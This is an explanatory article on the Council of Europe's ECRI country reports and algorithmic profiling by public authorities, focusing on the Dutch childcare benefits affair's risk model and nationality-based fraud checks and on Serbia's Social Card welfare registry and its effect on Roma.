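# ECRI's country reports on algorithmic profiling by public authorities and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

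## How ECRI monitors states, and what it said about Dutch profiling up to 2019

The European Commission against Racism and Intolerance (ECRI) is the anti-racism monitoring body of the Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation separate from the European Union. Despite its name, ECRI has no connection with the European Commission, the EU's executive. Its members are independent experts who mainly produce periodic country reports. Each report reviews racism and intolerance in one member state and makes recommendations to its government.

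For most of ECRI's history, these reports dealt with matters such as hate speech, violence, schooling, work and the police. More recently, some have also covered algorithmic risk profiling, the use of software to score people or select them for checks based on characteristics that supposedly predict fraud or another offence. The best-known case is the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which the tax authority wrongly accused parents of fraud and demanded that they repay their benefits. ECRI published a report on the Netherlands in 2019, before the scale of the affair became public.

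### How a country report comes about

ECRI reviews nine or ten member states a year, covering each about once every five years. In the foreword to its fifth report on the Netherlands, ECRI (2019) explained that it first studies national and international written sources, then visits the country and meets officials and non-governmental organisations. It then discusses a draft with the government in confidence, mainly so that the government can point out factual errors. A government that still disagrees may ask ECRI to print its viewpoint as an appendix.

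The foreword also states that ECRI's reports "are not the result of inquiries or testimonial evidence". ECRI does not investigate a particular agency, question witnesses or test a computer system. It relies on what researchers, journalists, courts and the authorities have already revealed, and on what people tell it during the visit. A country report can therefore miss a practice that an administration has not disclosed.

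The fifth Dutch report came out on 4 June 2019 but covers events only up to 5 December 2018, when ECRI examined the first draft. ECRI also doesn't keep strictly to its five-year cycle. *Country monitoring in the Netherlands*, its list of all its Dutch reports, dates the fourth to October 2013, the fifth to June 2019 and the sixth to March 2026.

### Priority recommendations and legal force

Between country reports, ECRI checks only the recommendations it has marked as priorities and leaves the rest until the next cycle. In the fifth cycle, it marked up to two per report. According to the Council of Europe, ECRI writes to the government two years after publication to ask what it has done about these recommendations. It then uses the reply and other sources to write short "conclusions" on whether the state has followed them.

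For example, ECRI set the Netherlands three priorities in 2013. One was a national strategy against racism, which ECRI judged partly implemented in 2016 and fully implemented in 2019. Another was a law making racist motivation an aggravating circumstance in sentencing. The Netherlands had still not enacted one by 2019, so ECRI recommended it again.

ECRI's recommendations and conclusions do not bind states or carry a penalty, and ECRI itself speaks of "suggestions and proposals". Any force they have is political. In a text on ethnic profiling, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2020), which consists of national parliamentarians, called on member states to implement ECRI's recommendations in full, above all those on policing. The Council of Europe (2022) also submitted ECRI's Dutch report and conclusions to the United Nations for its periodic review of the country's human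 rights record. A government that ignores ECRI may therefore have to explain itself in more than one place.

### What ECRI means by racial profiling

Besides country reports, ECRI issues General Policy Recommendations, which address all member states on one theme. In its recommendation on policing, ECRI (2007) defined racial profiling as the police's use of grounds such as race, colour, language, religion, nationality or ethnic origin in control, surveillance or investigation, "with no objective and reasonable justification". To be justified, the use of these grounds must have a legitimate aim and be proportionate to it. ECRI judges proportionality by whether the measure works, whether a less invasive one would do, and how much it harms the individual and the standing of the group. It thinks the police can hardly ever justify using such grounds unless they are looking for a particular suspect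 whose description they have.

The activities that ECRI listed include data mining, so it was already considering computerised profiling in 2007. But it considered only profiling by the police, which it defined as bodies with the power to use force to maintain law and order. That definition covers border guards and intelligence services but not a benefits office that scores applications, although the general prohibition of racial discrimination still applies to such an office.

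### The study of 2018

ECRI went beyond policing when it commissioned a study of automated decisions from a Dutch law professor, according to the Council of Europe's *AI and discrimination* page. *Discrimination, Artificial Intelligence, and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) began with existing law, which distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse than others in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic such as racial origin. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule or practice that looks neutral but puts one group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. For example, an order to stop every woman in a headscarf, a case taken from ECRI's policing guidance, falls mainly on Muslim women even though it does not mention religion.

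Indirect discrimination does not require intent. The complainant has to show, usually with statistics, that the practice disadvantages a protected group more than others, and the other side can then try to justify it. Zuiderveen Borgesius expected automated systems to cause indirect discrimination by accident more often than deliberately.

The way such systems learn explains most of this. A self-learning program searches past cases for characteristics that went together with a certain outcome, then looks for the same characteristics in new cases, so prejudice in the old decisions passes into the new ones. In the 1980s, a British medical school used a program modelled on its earlier admissions, and the program disadvantaged women and applicants with an immigrant background, just as the human selectors had done.

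The choice of whom to check can also distort the data. If the police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily although its crime rate is average, they will record more crime there, and the records will then seem to justify still more patrols. The same loop could form wherever an authority learns about offences mainly through its own checks.

Deleting ethnicity from the data does not solve the problem, because other data can stand in for it. A bank that refuses loans by postcode may in effect refuse them by origin, if people of one origin are concentrated in the postcodes it refuses. Such predictions are also wrong about many individuals. If 80% of the people in a postcode pay their bills late, a lender that rejects everyone there also rejects the 20% who pay on time. An official who reviews the result may not catch the mistake, because people tend to trust a computer's advice, which researchers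 call automation bias, and often lack the time or knowledge to question it.

Zuiderveen Borgesius mentioned public-sector decisions on pensions, housing assistance and unemployment benefits, but took the worked examples from criminal justice. One was COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among people who did not reoffend, it had labelled black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The company behind COMPAS, which used a different standard of fairness, disputed that this made the program unfair. Statisticians have since shown that when reoffending rates differ between groups, a score cannot both mean the same thing for each group and produce equal error rates. An authority that buys such a system therefore accepts one kind of unfairness or the other, knowingly or not. None of the examples concerned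 detecting benefit fraud.

The study doubted that people would discover such discrimination themselves. Someone refused by a system cannot see why, or whether it refuses others of the same origin unusually often. The organisation using the system may not know either, since data protection law restricts the collection of sensitive data such as racial origin, which testing for bias often requires.

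Zuiderveen Borgesius therefore put much of the responsibility on public bodies. They should design their systems so that outsiders can audit them. They should also evaluate each system after a fixed period, say three years, and seriously consider abolishing it. Equality bodies (the national institutions that deal with discrimination complaints) could ask authorities to consult them before a project starts and could help check the training data.

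### The fifth Dutch report and police stops

ECRI adopted its fifth report on the Netherlands in April 2019, after this study had been published, but used none of its findings. The report contains nothing on algorithms, the tax authority or childcare benefit. The word "tax" occurs only in a suggestion that employers with good diversity practices might get tax reductions. State benefits are mentioned in a paragraph on the duties of those who receive public contracts or benefits, and in the bibliography, in the title of a news article about staffing agencies.

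Profiling comes up only in connection with the police. ECRI cited a 2017 survey by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, in which 61% of respondents of North African background in the Netherlands and 43% of those of Turkish background thought their most recent police stop was ethnic profiling. The EU averages for the same groups were 38% and 17%. These figures measure perceptions, and people who are stopped cannot know why the officer chose them.

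Better evidence came from a study that the Dutch authorities had commissioned. The study found that the police stopped people from minorities disproportionately often, and that 40% of proactive stops had no objective and reasonable justification. Only 33% of the stops produced any result, and 9% led to a provisional arrest. Officers overestimated both the value of such stops and their own intuition.

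The police had responded with a framework that required "objectifiable" grounds for every proactive check, and tested it in ten teams in 2018. ECRI found the framework too vague. It also regretted that the pilot did not seem to record even the reasons for stops, which made the effect impossible to measure. Some powers, such as those for traffic checks, had no legal limit.

ECRI's main proposal was a "reasonable suspicion" standard, set by law or binding regulation, under which the police could use their powers of control, surveillance and investigation only on a suspicion based on objective criteria. ECRI also wanted the police to collect data on stops systematically and to test forms on which officers would record the reason for each stop and its outcome. It returned to this subject in 2026. In principle, the suspicion standard would also be hard to reconcile with risk scoring, because a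 score reflects how often people with certain characteristics have offended, while suspicion concerns something about the particular person. But ECRI proposed the standard for the police and did not discuss other authorities.

The Dutch government's *Response from the Government to ECRI's 5th monitoring cycle report* rejected the premise, arguing that Dutch law already bases suspicion on objective criteria. Under Article 27 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, a person is a suspect only if facts or circumstances give reasonable grounds for suspicion. The government said the police could also carry out preventive checks, but only on objective grounds, because of the constitutional ban on discrimination and section 47a of the Police Act. It declined to introduce stop forms because of the paperwork. Officers would instead use a smartphone app that showed how often the police had already stopped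 someone and could log the circumstances and outcome of a check. The government also said that Dutch law offered no basis for registering ethnicity.

Controle Alt Delete (2020), a Dutch organisation that campaigns against ethnic profiling and excessive police force, checked the provisions. It objected that Article 27 concerns suspects, while ECRI had worried mainly about stops of people who are not suspected of anything, such as drivers and scooter riders. It also found that Section 47a exempts officers from working on the holidays of their religion or belief and does not mention preventive checks.

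The first objection seems right even by the government's account. The reply treats preventive checks separately from stops of suspects, and "objective grounds" for a check are a lower standard than suspicion. The app might show that the police had stopped one driver ten times, but without data on ethnicity nobody could use it to establish whether they stop some groups more than others.

ECRI's two priority recommendations to the Netherlands concerned an integration strategy and discrimination in the labour market. Police profiling was not among them, so the follow-up two years later would not cover it.

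### The gap in the General Equal Treatment Act

In the 2019 report, a few paragraphs on legislation come closest to the benefits affair. The General Equal Treatment Act, the main Dutch equality statute, covers the private sector but only some areas of the public sector. Article 1 of the Constitution prohibits discrimination everywhere, including by the police and the military, but it lacks some of the Act's advantages for complainants. Under the Act, once a complainant has presented facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must show that there was none. Complainants can also go to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the national equality body, which investigates complaints under the Act and gives opinions. These opinions are not binding, but the parties follow about three quarters of them.

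ECRI attributed the Act's limited scope to its origin in EU directives, which the Netherlands had transposed without adding much. It recommended extending the Act to the whole public sector, so that the rule on proof would apply there too. That rule would be very useful to someone singled out by software, since automated systems are difficult to look inside, as the 2018 study had found. ECRI also asked for an explicit legal duty on public authorities to promote equality and prevent discrimination.

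The Dutch government saw no need for either. It said that unilateral action by public authorities, meaning decisions the state imposes using its public powers, fell under the Constitution and not as such under equal treatment legislation. In its view, the Constitution already imposed the duty ECRI wanted. It added that the Institute had not asked for a wider scope when it evaluated the Act in 2017.

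Neither side mentioned an exception that covers much of the benefits affair. The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 extends to social protection, including social security, and to social advantages. The Netherlands had transposed this in section 7a of the Act, which prohibits distinctions by race in those fields. The Act did not cover racial profiling in police stops, which are unilateral acts of government. Decisions on benefits are also unilateral, but section 7a allowed a parent who believed that an authority had withheld a benefit because of her origin to rely on the Act and complain to the Institute.

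In Dutch law, "race" includes colour, descent and national or ethnic origin. The Act treats nationality, in the sense of citizenship, as a separate ground, and the exception in section 7a does not list it. A parent who objected that an authority had selected applications by citizenship would therefore have to show that this amounted, directly or indirectly, to selection by origin.

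## The childcare benefits affair and ECRI's conclusions of December 2021

The Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud in the childcare benefits affair. Its risk classification model, the algorithm that many accounts blame, used nationality as an input, but it only selected applications for checking. Officials also looked up parents' nationalities themselves in fraud investigations, and strict recovery rules left parents of any origin with large debts for small mistakes.

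### Advances and repayments

Childcare benefit covers part of what working or studying parents pay a registered childcare centre or childminder. The amount depends on the number of children, the hours, the hourly price and the parents' income. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) set out the rules in *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022), its statistical study of the affair. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance, based on the parents' own figures for hours and income. It fixes the final amount only after their income tax assessment for that year, and can revise it for up to five years. Parents must report any changes and bear the risk of mistakes.

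Paying benefits in advance always leads to some repayments, but here they could be very large. The law originally required the tax authority to recover every overpayment in full, and a small fault could cost parents the entire benefit. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) gives as examples a missing signature on the childcare contract and a late or incomplete payment of the parents' own contribution. The highest administrative court, a division of the Council of State, accepted this strict approach until October 2019, when it ruled that the harm to parents could be considered under the same law.

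Parents in debt could normally repay in 24 monthly instalments or ask for a plan suited to their means. The tax authority refused such a plan to anyone it had marked for "intent or gross negligence". It had to prove intent or gross negligence in each case, but from at least 2012 to 2019 it also applied the label automatically to people who owed more than a set amount. The parents with the largest debts were therefore the least likely to get affordable terms. Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received the label, and a later sample suggested that about 94% of them should not have received it.

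### The risk classification model

Most public knowledge of the model comes from the Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), which published *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* in July 2020. It began investigating after a tip in April 2017. That July, the tax authority denied holding data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities or using nationality to select people for extra checks. Its director of benefits admitted in April 2019 that these statements were incorrect or incomplete. The investigators visited the tax authority's offices twice, questioned staff, inspected the computer systems and obtained eight versions of the model's scorecard.

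The tax authority started using the model in 2013. It trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications, which produced a scorecard that gave points for each of several dozen indicators, including the number of children, the distance between the home and the childcare provider, and whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Every month, the model applied the scorecard to new applications and changes to existing ones, giving each a score between 0 and 1. A higher score meant that the application more closely resembled the incorrect examples.

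Staff told the investigators that officials checked the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand. The tax authority also described the cut-off differently, saying that in principle officials checked everything above 0.8 and then the highest scores below that. The official who received a case could not see which indicators had raised its score, and so could not disregard a bad reason for selecting it. During the check, the tax authority could withhold the new advance and ask the parents for documents. If everything was in order, it paid the benefit with any arrears. A high score did not by itself create a debt, but it exposed parents to a check under rules that punished small mistakes severely.

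The nationality indicator recorded only whether the applicant was Dutch. Dutch people with a second nationality counted as Dutch, and the model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. According to the director, being foreign raised the score but could not produce a high one without other indicators. The Data Protection Authority found documentary proof that the indicator was in use from March 2016 to October 2018, although the tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013. The tax authority dropped the indicator because it no longer improved the predictions.

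The tax authority had a legitimate reason to look at nationality, since foreigners qualify for the benefit only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully. But the indicator did not measure lawful residence. A German registered with a Dutch municipality and a Moroccan with a valid residence permit both qualify, yet both scored as riskier than a Dutch applicant. An indicator that combined nationality with registration or residence status would have predicted entitlement more accurately. The Data Protection Authority therefore concluded that using nationality was unnecessary and unlawful, and that it was discriminatory because nothing justified it.

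Amnesty International went further and called the model racial profiling. It relied on the Data Protection Authority's findings, parliamentary papers and letters from the government, and did no measurements of its own. It argued that an authority that uses nationality to predict fraud assumes that people of the same origin behave alike. It also pointed to a financial incentive, since the tax authority had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its anti-fraud work. Amnesty wanted a legal ban on nationality and ethnicity data in risk scoring, and on self-learning algorithms in public decisions with major effects on people. But it described the model as a small part of the affair and did not attribute all the harm to it.

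### Fraud investigations that used nationality

The tax authority also looked for organised fraud, and in these cases officials rather than the model chose whom to investigate. Political pressure had grown after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. In 2013, the tax authority set up a team known as CAF to find "facilitators" of such fraud, often childcare agencies. A case began with a tip, for example that a childminder's recorded hours were inconsistent, or that someone had logged in under several people's identities from one internet address.

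Officials then requested data on all parents connected with the tip, including their first and second nationalities. From 2014, they listed the nationalities in a summary called a quick scan. The tax authority said that a shared nationality, like family ties or a shared neighbourhood, could point to organised abuse. The Data Protection Authority found no evidence that this information had ever helped an investigation. The model did not select these cases, although officials sometimes looked up the risk scores of the parents involved.

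In two cases in 2014, officials requested data on everyone of a particular nationality. One began with false tax deductions for gifts, which investigators had traced to an internet address at a Ghanaian organisation in Amsterdam. The tip concerned 120 to 150 people, but the tax authority searched for all benefit applicants with Ghanaian nationality and found 6,047 who had applied for childcare benefit. The Data Protection Authority could not establish why the search was so wide. The other case began when two identity numbers from an earlier fraud investigation became active again. The tax authority retrieved the data of 363 Bulgarian applicants, classed 246 of them as risky and decided to write to them.

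The Data Protection Authority also judged these practices unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority admitted that it had gone too far, and in June 2019 it stopped requesting nationality in fraud investigations.

### What the Institute measured

These findings showed how the tax authority used nationality, but not how much more often it checked people of foreign origin. Several dozen parents had complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights from December 2020 onwards. The Institute used its powers to demand data on everyone who received childcare benefit in 2014 (527,838 people) and 2018 (664,036 people).

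The Institute counted people as of foreign descent if they had a foreign nationality, with or without Dutch nationality, or had moved to the Netherlands since 1989. It counted everyone else as of Dutch descent, including immigrants' children who were born in the Netherlands and had only Dutch nationality. The table shows what share of each group the tax authority selected or registered in each way.

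| Measure | 2014: Dutch descent | 2014: foreign descent | 2018: Dutch descent | 2018: foreign descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classification model | 0.33% | 2.69% | 0.16% | 0.91% |
| Rule selecting high benefits | 0.48% | 2.63% | 0.61% | 2.13% |
| CAF investigations | 0.07% | 1.05% | Ended | Ended |
| Checks before the final award | 10.37% | 16.56% | 17.82% | 21.17% |
| "Intent or gross negligence" label | 0.48% | 3.25% | 0.05% | 0.27% |
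| Listed in the FSV fraud database | 1.59% | 7.82% | 1.27% | 4.77% |

The FSV was a tax authority database of nearly 250,000people recorded for proven fraud or signs of fraud, in taxes as well as benefits. The Institute checked whether each recipient had ever been in it, so a registration might date from another year or concern another matter. To find who had been labelled with "intent or gross negligence", the Institute had to search officials' free-text notes, which makes those figures less reliable.

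The model selected fewer than 3% of parents of foreign descent even in 2014. The largest relative gap between the groups was in the CAF investigations, which officials ran themselves. The ordinary checks before the final award affected far more people, but the gap there was much smaller. Blaming only the model therefore leaves out most of the checks and the most unequal ones.

Removing nationality from the scorecard would not have closed the gap either. The model treated people with dual nationality as Dutch, yet it selected 1.43% of them in 2014, more than four times the rate for people of Dutch descent. Other indicators must therefore have raised their scores. The rule for high benefits, which selected applications by amount, also selected people of foreign descent far more often. This fits the warning in the 2018 study for ECRI that other data can stand in for origin.

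Officials checked 100 applications each month, or 1,200 a year, but even the lower rate for 2014 implies that the model flagged more than 1,700 people that year. Either the number of checks varied, or the model labelled more applications high-risk than officials checked.

The Institute found that the number of children, the applicant's sex and the type of childcare did not explain the differences. It called this a first rough analysis and did not compare people with similar incomes, which is a significant gap because the benefit depends on income and one of the rules selected high benefits. The study shows clearly that the tax authority checked people of foreign descent more often, but it does not explain why.

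### From selection rates to a presumption of discrimination

In equality law, a complainant does not need to know why a rule selects one group more often than another. In a hypothetical example, a computer rule selects 400 of the 80,000 parents of Dutch descent who receive a benefit (0.5%) and 500 of the 20,000 recipient parents of foreign descent (2.5%).

The Institute expressed such differences as an odds ratio. For parents of Dutch descent, the odds of selection are 400 to 79,600, or about 0.0050. For parents of foreign descent, they are 500 to 19,500, or about 0.0256. The odds ratio is therefore about 5.1 (0.0256 ÷ 0.0050). If the two groups were the same size, about 84 of every 100 selected parents would be of foreign descent (5.1 ÷ 6.1).

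European case law requires a "considerably" higher percentage in one group, or a smaller difference that persists over time, but sets no exact threshold. The odds ratios for the model were 8.39 in 2014 and 5.74 in 2018. The lowest odds ratio the Institute found for the model, the high-benefit rule and the CAF investigations was 3.52, which corresponds to a 78–22 split. According to an account of the method published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the Institute considered this enough because it was more than 25 points away from an even split. The Institute accepted the smaller gap in the checks before the final award because the gap appeared in both years.

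In the example, a selected parent of foreign descent could use these figures to establish a presumption of indirect discrimination. She would not have to prove that her own origin led to her selection. The authority could rebut the presumption by proving that factors unrelated to origin caused the difference.

Otherwise, the authority would have to justify the rule by showing that it served a legitimate aim, that criteria with less unequal effects could not have achieved that aim, and that the harm to the parent was proportionate. Preventing wrong payments is a legitimate aim, but the authority would still need evidence that, for instance, random checks would not have worked as well. If the authority had used origin directly, it could not rely on such a justification, only on an exception in the statute.

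Another legal obstacle was that section 7a of the General Equal Treatment Act does not cover nationality, and the Data Protection Authority had found discrimination by nationality, not race. The EU Court of Justice had also held, in two cases about people from outside the EU, that treating foreigners in general unequally was not ethnic discrimination, because it did not affect a particular ethnic group.

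The Institute replied that those cases compared EU citizens with people from other countries, whereas it was comparing people of Dutch and foreign descent. It relied on *Biao v Denmark* (2016), in which the European Court of Human Rights treated a disadvantage for Danes of foreign origin as ethnic discrimination. It added that the Dutch Act gives wider protection than EU law requires, and that an authority that uses nationality to predict behaviour is treating it as more than a legal status. This seems the better view of the affair, since many of the affected parents were Dutch nationals who differed from other applicants only in their origin.

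The Institute concluded that the presumption applied to every complaint before it, but that it would still have to judge each one separately. It issued three individual findings in 2023. The tax authority had taken about five months to supply each of the two sets of statistics the parents needed.

### The political consequences and the number of victims

A parliamentary committee had already called the parents' treatment an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. In May 2022, the state secretary for finance acknowledged that the tax authority's use of the FSV database amounted to forms of institutional racism. The admission did not cover the risk classification model or the recovery rules.

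By May 2025, 69,251 parents had registered as possible victims, not all of whom the government had necessarily recognised as victims. The number registered is about twice the highest estimate of how many people received the "intent or gross negligence" label, but parents could also get into serious trouble without the label. It is far below the number of people in the FSV, because that database also covered taxes and other benefits.

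About 70% of victims had a migration background, a category that includes Dutch-born children of immigrants. Almost half of recognised victims were foreign-born, according to Statistics Netherlands figures that the Institute cited in 2022.

Between 2015 and 2020, the authorities placed at least 1,115 children of victims in care. This count covers a shorter period than the registrations and does not show how many of the children would have stayed at home if their parents had not been in debt.

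### ECRI's follow-up in 2021

ECRI was following up on its priority recommendations to the Netherlands while much of this was happening. The government sent its report on 20 August 2021 and added clarifications on 4 October, and ECRI took nothing after that date into account. By then, the Data Protection Authority had published its findings and the government had resigned. Only Amnesty's report, which appeared three weeks later, was too late for ECRI to consider.

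ECRI's *Conclusions on the Implementation of the Recommendations in Respect of the Netherlands* (2022), adopted on 7 December 2021 and published in March 2022, deal only with integration and the labour market and do not mention the childcare benefits affair.

ECRI had asked for an integration strategy that treated integration as a two-way process, with free courses from the start. The Netherlands had not adopted one. From January 2022, a new law would make municipalities responsible for individual integration plans and make courses free for newly arriving asylum seekers. But asylum seekers who had applied earlier still had to pay, many with loans of up to about €10,000, and so did most other migrants from outside the EU. People who did not pass the final exam within three years faced fines. ECRI welcomed the improvements but considered its recommendation not yet implemented.

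ECRI reached the same conclusion about its request for indicators and measurable targets in the action plan against labour market discrimination. The government replied that it could not measure every part of the plan. A bill to strengthen the labour inspectorate's supervision of recruitment was still before parliament, and ECRI noted that its outcome was unpredictable because the country had not formed a new government since the elections of March 2021. ECRI did not mention that the previous government had resigned over the childcare benefits affair.

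The follow-up procedure explains the omission. ECRI had fixed its two priorities in 2019 and now examined only what the government had done about them. According to the foreword, the conclusions "concern only the specific interim follow-up recommendations". New events, however serious, could affect ECRI's assessment of a priority but could not be assessed separately.

In 2019, ECRI also recommended extending the General Equal Treatment Act to the whole public sector. If it had made that recommendation a priority, its 2021 conclusions might have covered the affair, because the government would have had to report that year on how it protected people from discrimination by public authorities and could hardly have left out the tax authority. ECRI did not address the subject until its next full report on the Netherlands, in March 2026.

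## Serbia's automated welfare checks and ECRI's reports on other states

ECRI's report on Serbia, published in June 2024, has a section on welfare automation (ECRI, 2024). It examines the Social Card registry, a central database that Serbia uses to check whether people qualify for social assistance. The registry compares official records with the eligibility rules and alerts a social worker when it finds a mismatch. Unlike the Dutch risk classification model, it does not try to predict who might commit fraud.

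ECRI was mainly worried about the effect on Roma. There is good evidence that people lost support because of wrong or misleading records. It is much less clear how many did, or whether Roma recipients lost support more often than others.

### How the registry works

Serbia's parliament adopted the Social Card Law in February 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. Until then, applicants had to collect documents from several offices to prove they qualified. The registry instead pulls the data automatically from the interior ministry, the tax administration, the pension fund, the employment service and the land and housing records. It holds about 130 types of personal data, some of them about relatives and former partners, and about 1,400 officials can use it.

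Amnesty International's December 2023 study, *Trapped by Automation*, gives the most detailed description of the registry. The authorities declined to publish the registry's documentation, so Amnesty pieced together how it works from tender documents, letters from the labour ministry, interviews and recipients' papers.

The registry periodically compares each household's data with the conditions in a separate statute, the Law on Social Protection. In October 2023, a single person's monthly income had to be below 11,445 dinars (about €97), which was less than the absolute poverty line of 12,500 dinars. The statute also limits land, housing and movable property such as cars. If the records suggest that a household has exceeded a limit, the registry sends the local centre for social work a notification marked red, yellow or green according to urgency. A social worker then investigates and can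 leave the benefit unchanged, reduce it or stop it.

Some notifications help recipients by pointing out other benefits they could claim. The ministry counted 106,838 such cases in the first year. But the registry stops processing the data of people who lose their assistance, so it does not detect when they become poor enough to qualify again. They must wait three months and then reapply. The ministry told Amnesty that processing their data without a request would breach data protection law.

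### Wrong records and strict rules

Legally, the social worker makes the decision. However, most of the recipients Amnesty interviewed said that social workers had blamed "the new system" and said they could not overrule it. Some social workers told Amnesty that overruling it was technically impossible. Others feared sanctions, because the ministry could now monitor their work. Social workers often followed the registry even after finding that its data were wrong. Automation bias may explain part of this, but an official who knows that the data are wrong and is afraid to say so has a different problem, which training would not solve.

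One woman had earned 6,000 dinars from four days' work, but the tax records showed 150,000. She lost her assistance although she produced proof from the state's own social insurance register. Another woman, whom Amnesty calls Mirjana, received a donation of 20,000 dinars for her daughter's funeral, which the registry treated as income. She won her second appeal months later. The ministry, which had earlier described the income data as "100% accurate", blamed a social worker's mistake and said that errors in the data were impossible.

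Car records caused a different problem. To avoid tax, scrap dealers often buy old cars from Roma without transferring the registration, so the seller still owns several cars on paper. Social workers knew this and used to be able to ignore such records. According to Amnesty, the registry left them much less room to do so.

In other cases, people lost assistance under harsh rules even though the data was correct. Staff in the town of Kraljevo told Amnesty that more than a hundred families in one informal settlement had lost assistance after the registry detected earnings from selling scrap and other recyclable materials. The income limit was already law, but social workers had previously overlooked small, irregular earnings. Better data would not have helped these families, who needed a higher limit or officials with some discretion.

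### What ECRI recommended

Well before this study, Amnesty International's *Serbia’s Social Card Law* (2023), submitted to ECRI in March of that year, argued that the law disproportionately affected Roma and left people unable to challenge decisions. The letters that stopped their assistance mentioned data from an electronic database only in general terms, so recipients could not tell which record to dispute. ECRI cited the submission in support of its own concerns about both points.

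In paragraphs 96 to 98, ECRI wrote that 34,686 of 211,266 beneficiaries, more than 16%, had been "excluded from the social protection system" between March 2022 and August 2023, and that most of those excluded were Roma. They had 15 days to appeal, but the reported lack of transparency made a challenge "virtually impossible". ECRI accepted that algorithmic systems could be useful if they came with strong safeguards against discrimination, including indirect discrimination.

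In paragraph 99, it recommended that Serbia "fundamentally review the decision-making process involving algorithmic systems" in social assistance, so that Roma and other groups have equal opportunities to benefit and do not suffer discrimination. The review should involve equality bodies and civil society organisations, and put particular emphasis on:

- potential bias in the production of training data
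- transparency in how the systems operate and how officials decide
- awareness-raising among the professionals concerned
- effective remedies
- a "powerful oversight mechanism".

The point about training data applies poorly to the registry, because neither Amnesty nor the government describes it as a self-learning system like the Dutch model. The registry applies limits that parliament and the government have set. The accuracy of the tax, vehicle and property records matters more, as does who has to correct errors in them. The ministry told Amnesty that recipients themselves had to get mistakes corrected in the original database. ECRI's recommendation does not mention this requirement, although better remedies and more transparency would make such mistakes easier to find and challenge.

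### The government's reply and the word "algorithm"

In a viewpoint appended to the report, the Serbian government described the registry as "a source of data" for administrative procedures. It said the Social Card Law was a technical law that set no conditions for benefits, and that the conditions in the Law on Social Protection had not changed. According to the government, social workers had to check the facts, visit the family and base their decisions on all the evidence. It added that recipients could inspect their data and ask for corrections through an online portal, and could appeal, with free legal aid if they were poor.

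The government agreed that algorithmic decision-making could lead to discrimination, but said this could not happen with the registry because it did not use such decision-making. In its letters to Amnesty, the labour ministry had gone further and denied that the registry involved any automation.

Amnesty's vocabulary has changed. In its submission to ECRI, it referred to "algorithmic systems and automated decision-making". In *The Social Card Registry in Serbia*, a talk on Amnesty's findings given in or after April 2024, Jelena Sesar stressed that the registry "does not involve algorithmic decision-making". Sesar called it "fairly rudimentary semi-automated decision-making", in which the software selects cases and social workers have the final say, at least in theory.

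The government and Sesar agree that the software does not itself decide who receives assistance. But the ministry is wrong to deny any automation, since the registry collects data, compares it with the rules and sends notifications without anyone requesting it. A fixed procedure of this kind is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word, so ECRI's description of a decision-making process "involving" algorithmic systems is accurate.

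Discrimination can occur even when decisions are not automated. In the Dutch affair, officials also made the decisions after the model had selected the applications. Discrimination depends on whether the selection or the data behind it puts one group at a disadvantage, and whether officials can and do correct this.

The Dutch model scored an application by how closely it resembled earlier incorrect ones, so parents could get a high score when nothing was wrong with their own application, and they could not disprove the resemblance. A Serbian notification, by contrast, concerns the household itself, for example a payment it received or a car it owns, and the recipient can at least try to show that it is wrong. Strictly speaking, the Serbian system is not algorithmic risk profiling, because the registry checks for apparent breaches of the rules and not for characteristics thought to predict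 fraud.

The Serbian registry is still harmful. It monitors recipients continually, while the Dutch model selected a small share of applications. In both countries, much of the harm came from the strict benefit rules themselves.

### The fall in recipients

The number of people receiving social assistance was already falling before the registry came into use, and it fell further afterwards. The figures below come from Amnesty and ECRI, except the last, which is calculated from Sesar's statement that there were 44,000 fewer recipients in April 2024 than in March 2022.

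| Date | Recipients |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 268,000 |
| 2020 | about 210,000 |
| March 2022 (law takes effect) | 211,266 |
| August 2023 | about 176,000 |
| April 2024 | about 167,000 |

ECRI's figure of 34,686 excluded people seems to be the difference between two of these totals, 211,266 and the ministry's August 2023 count of 176,580. If so, it measures the net fall in recipients, not the number whom the authorities removed. The net fall includes recipients who died, emigrated or found work, and new recipients offset some of the removals.

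The government argued that the downward trend predated the registry and had several causes, such as higher employment and migration. The table partly supports this, since the fall between 2018 and 2020 was larger than any since. But the number was about the same in March 2022 as in 2020, and it began to fall again once the law took effect. Amnesty pointed out that the absolute poverty rate had stayed at about 7%, so a general rise in living standards is not a convincing explanation.

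One of the government's own explanations was the "greater visibility of income" and property, which is what the registry provides. Elsewhere in its reply, the government wrote that the registry had no influence on whether someone received assistance. It is hard to see how both statements can be true. If the registry shows an income that officials had previously overlooked, it has affected the outcome even though the legal limit is the same.

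The registry therefore probably caused part of the fall, but the totals cannot show how much. Measuring its effect would require knowing how many people lost assistance after a notification, and how many of those notifications were wrong. Amnesty wrote in 2023 that the ministry should have had separate figures but had not released them. Sesar later said the ministry did not hold them.

### What the evidence shows about Roma

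ECRI stated that most of the people excluded were Roma, citing an October 2022 post by the A 11 Initiative, a Serbian organisation that gives free legal aid to welfare recipients. The post concerned roughly 22,000 people who had lost support in the first months. It cannot cover the last ten months of ECRI's figures, which run to August 2023. Amnesty's submission relied on the same post, so it and ECRI's report are not independent evidence on this point.

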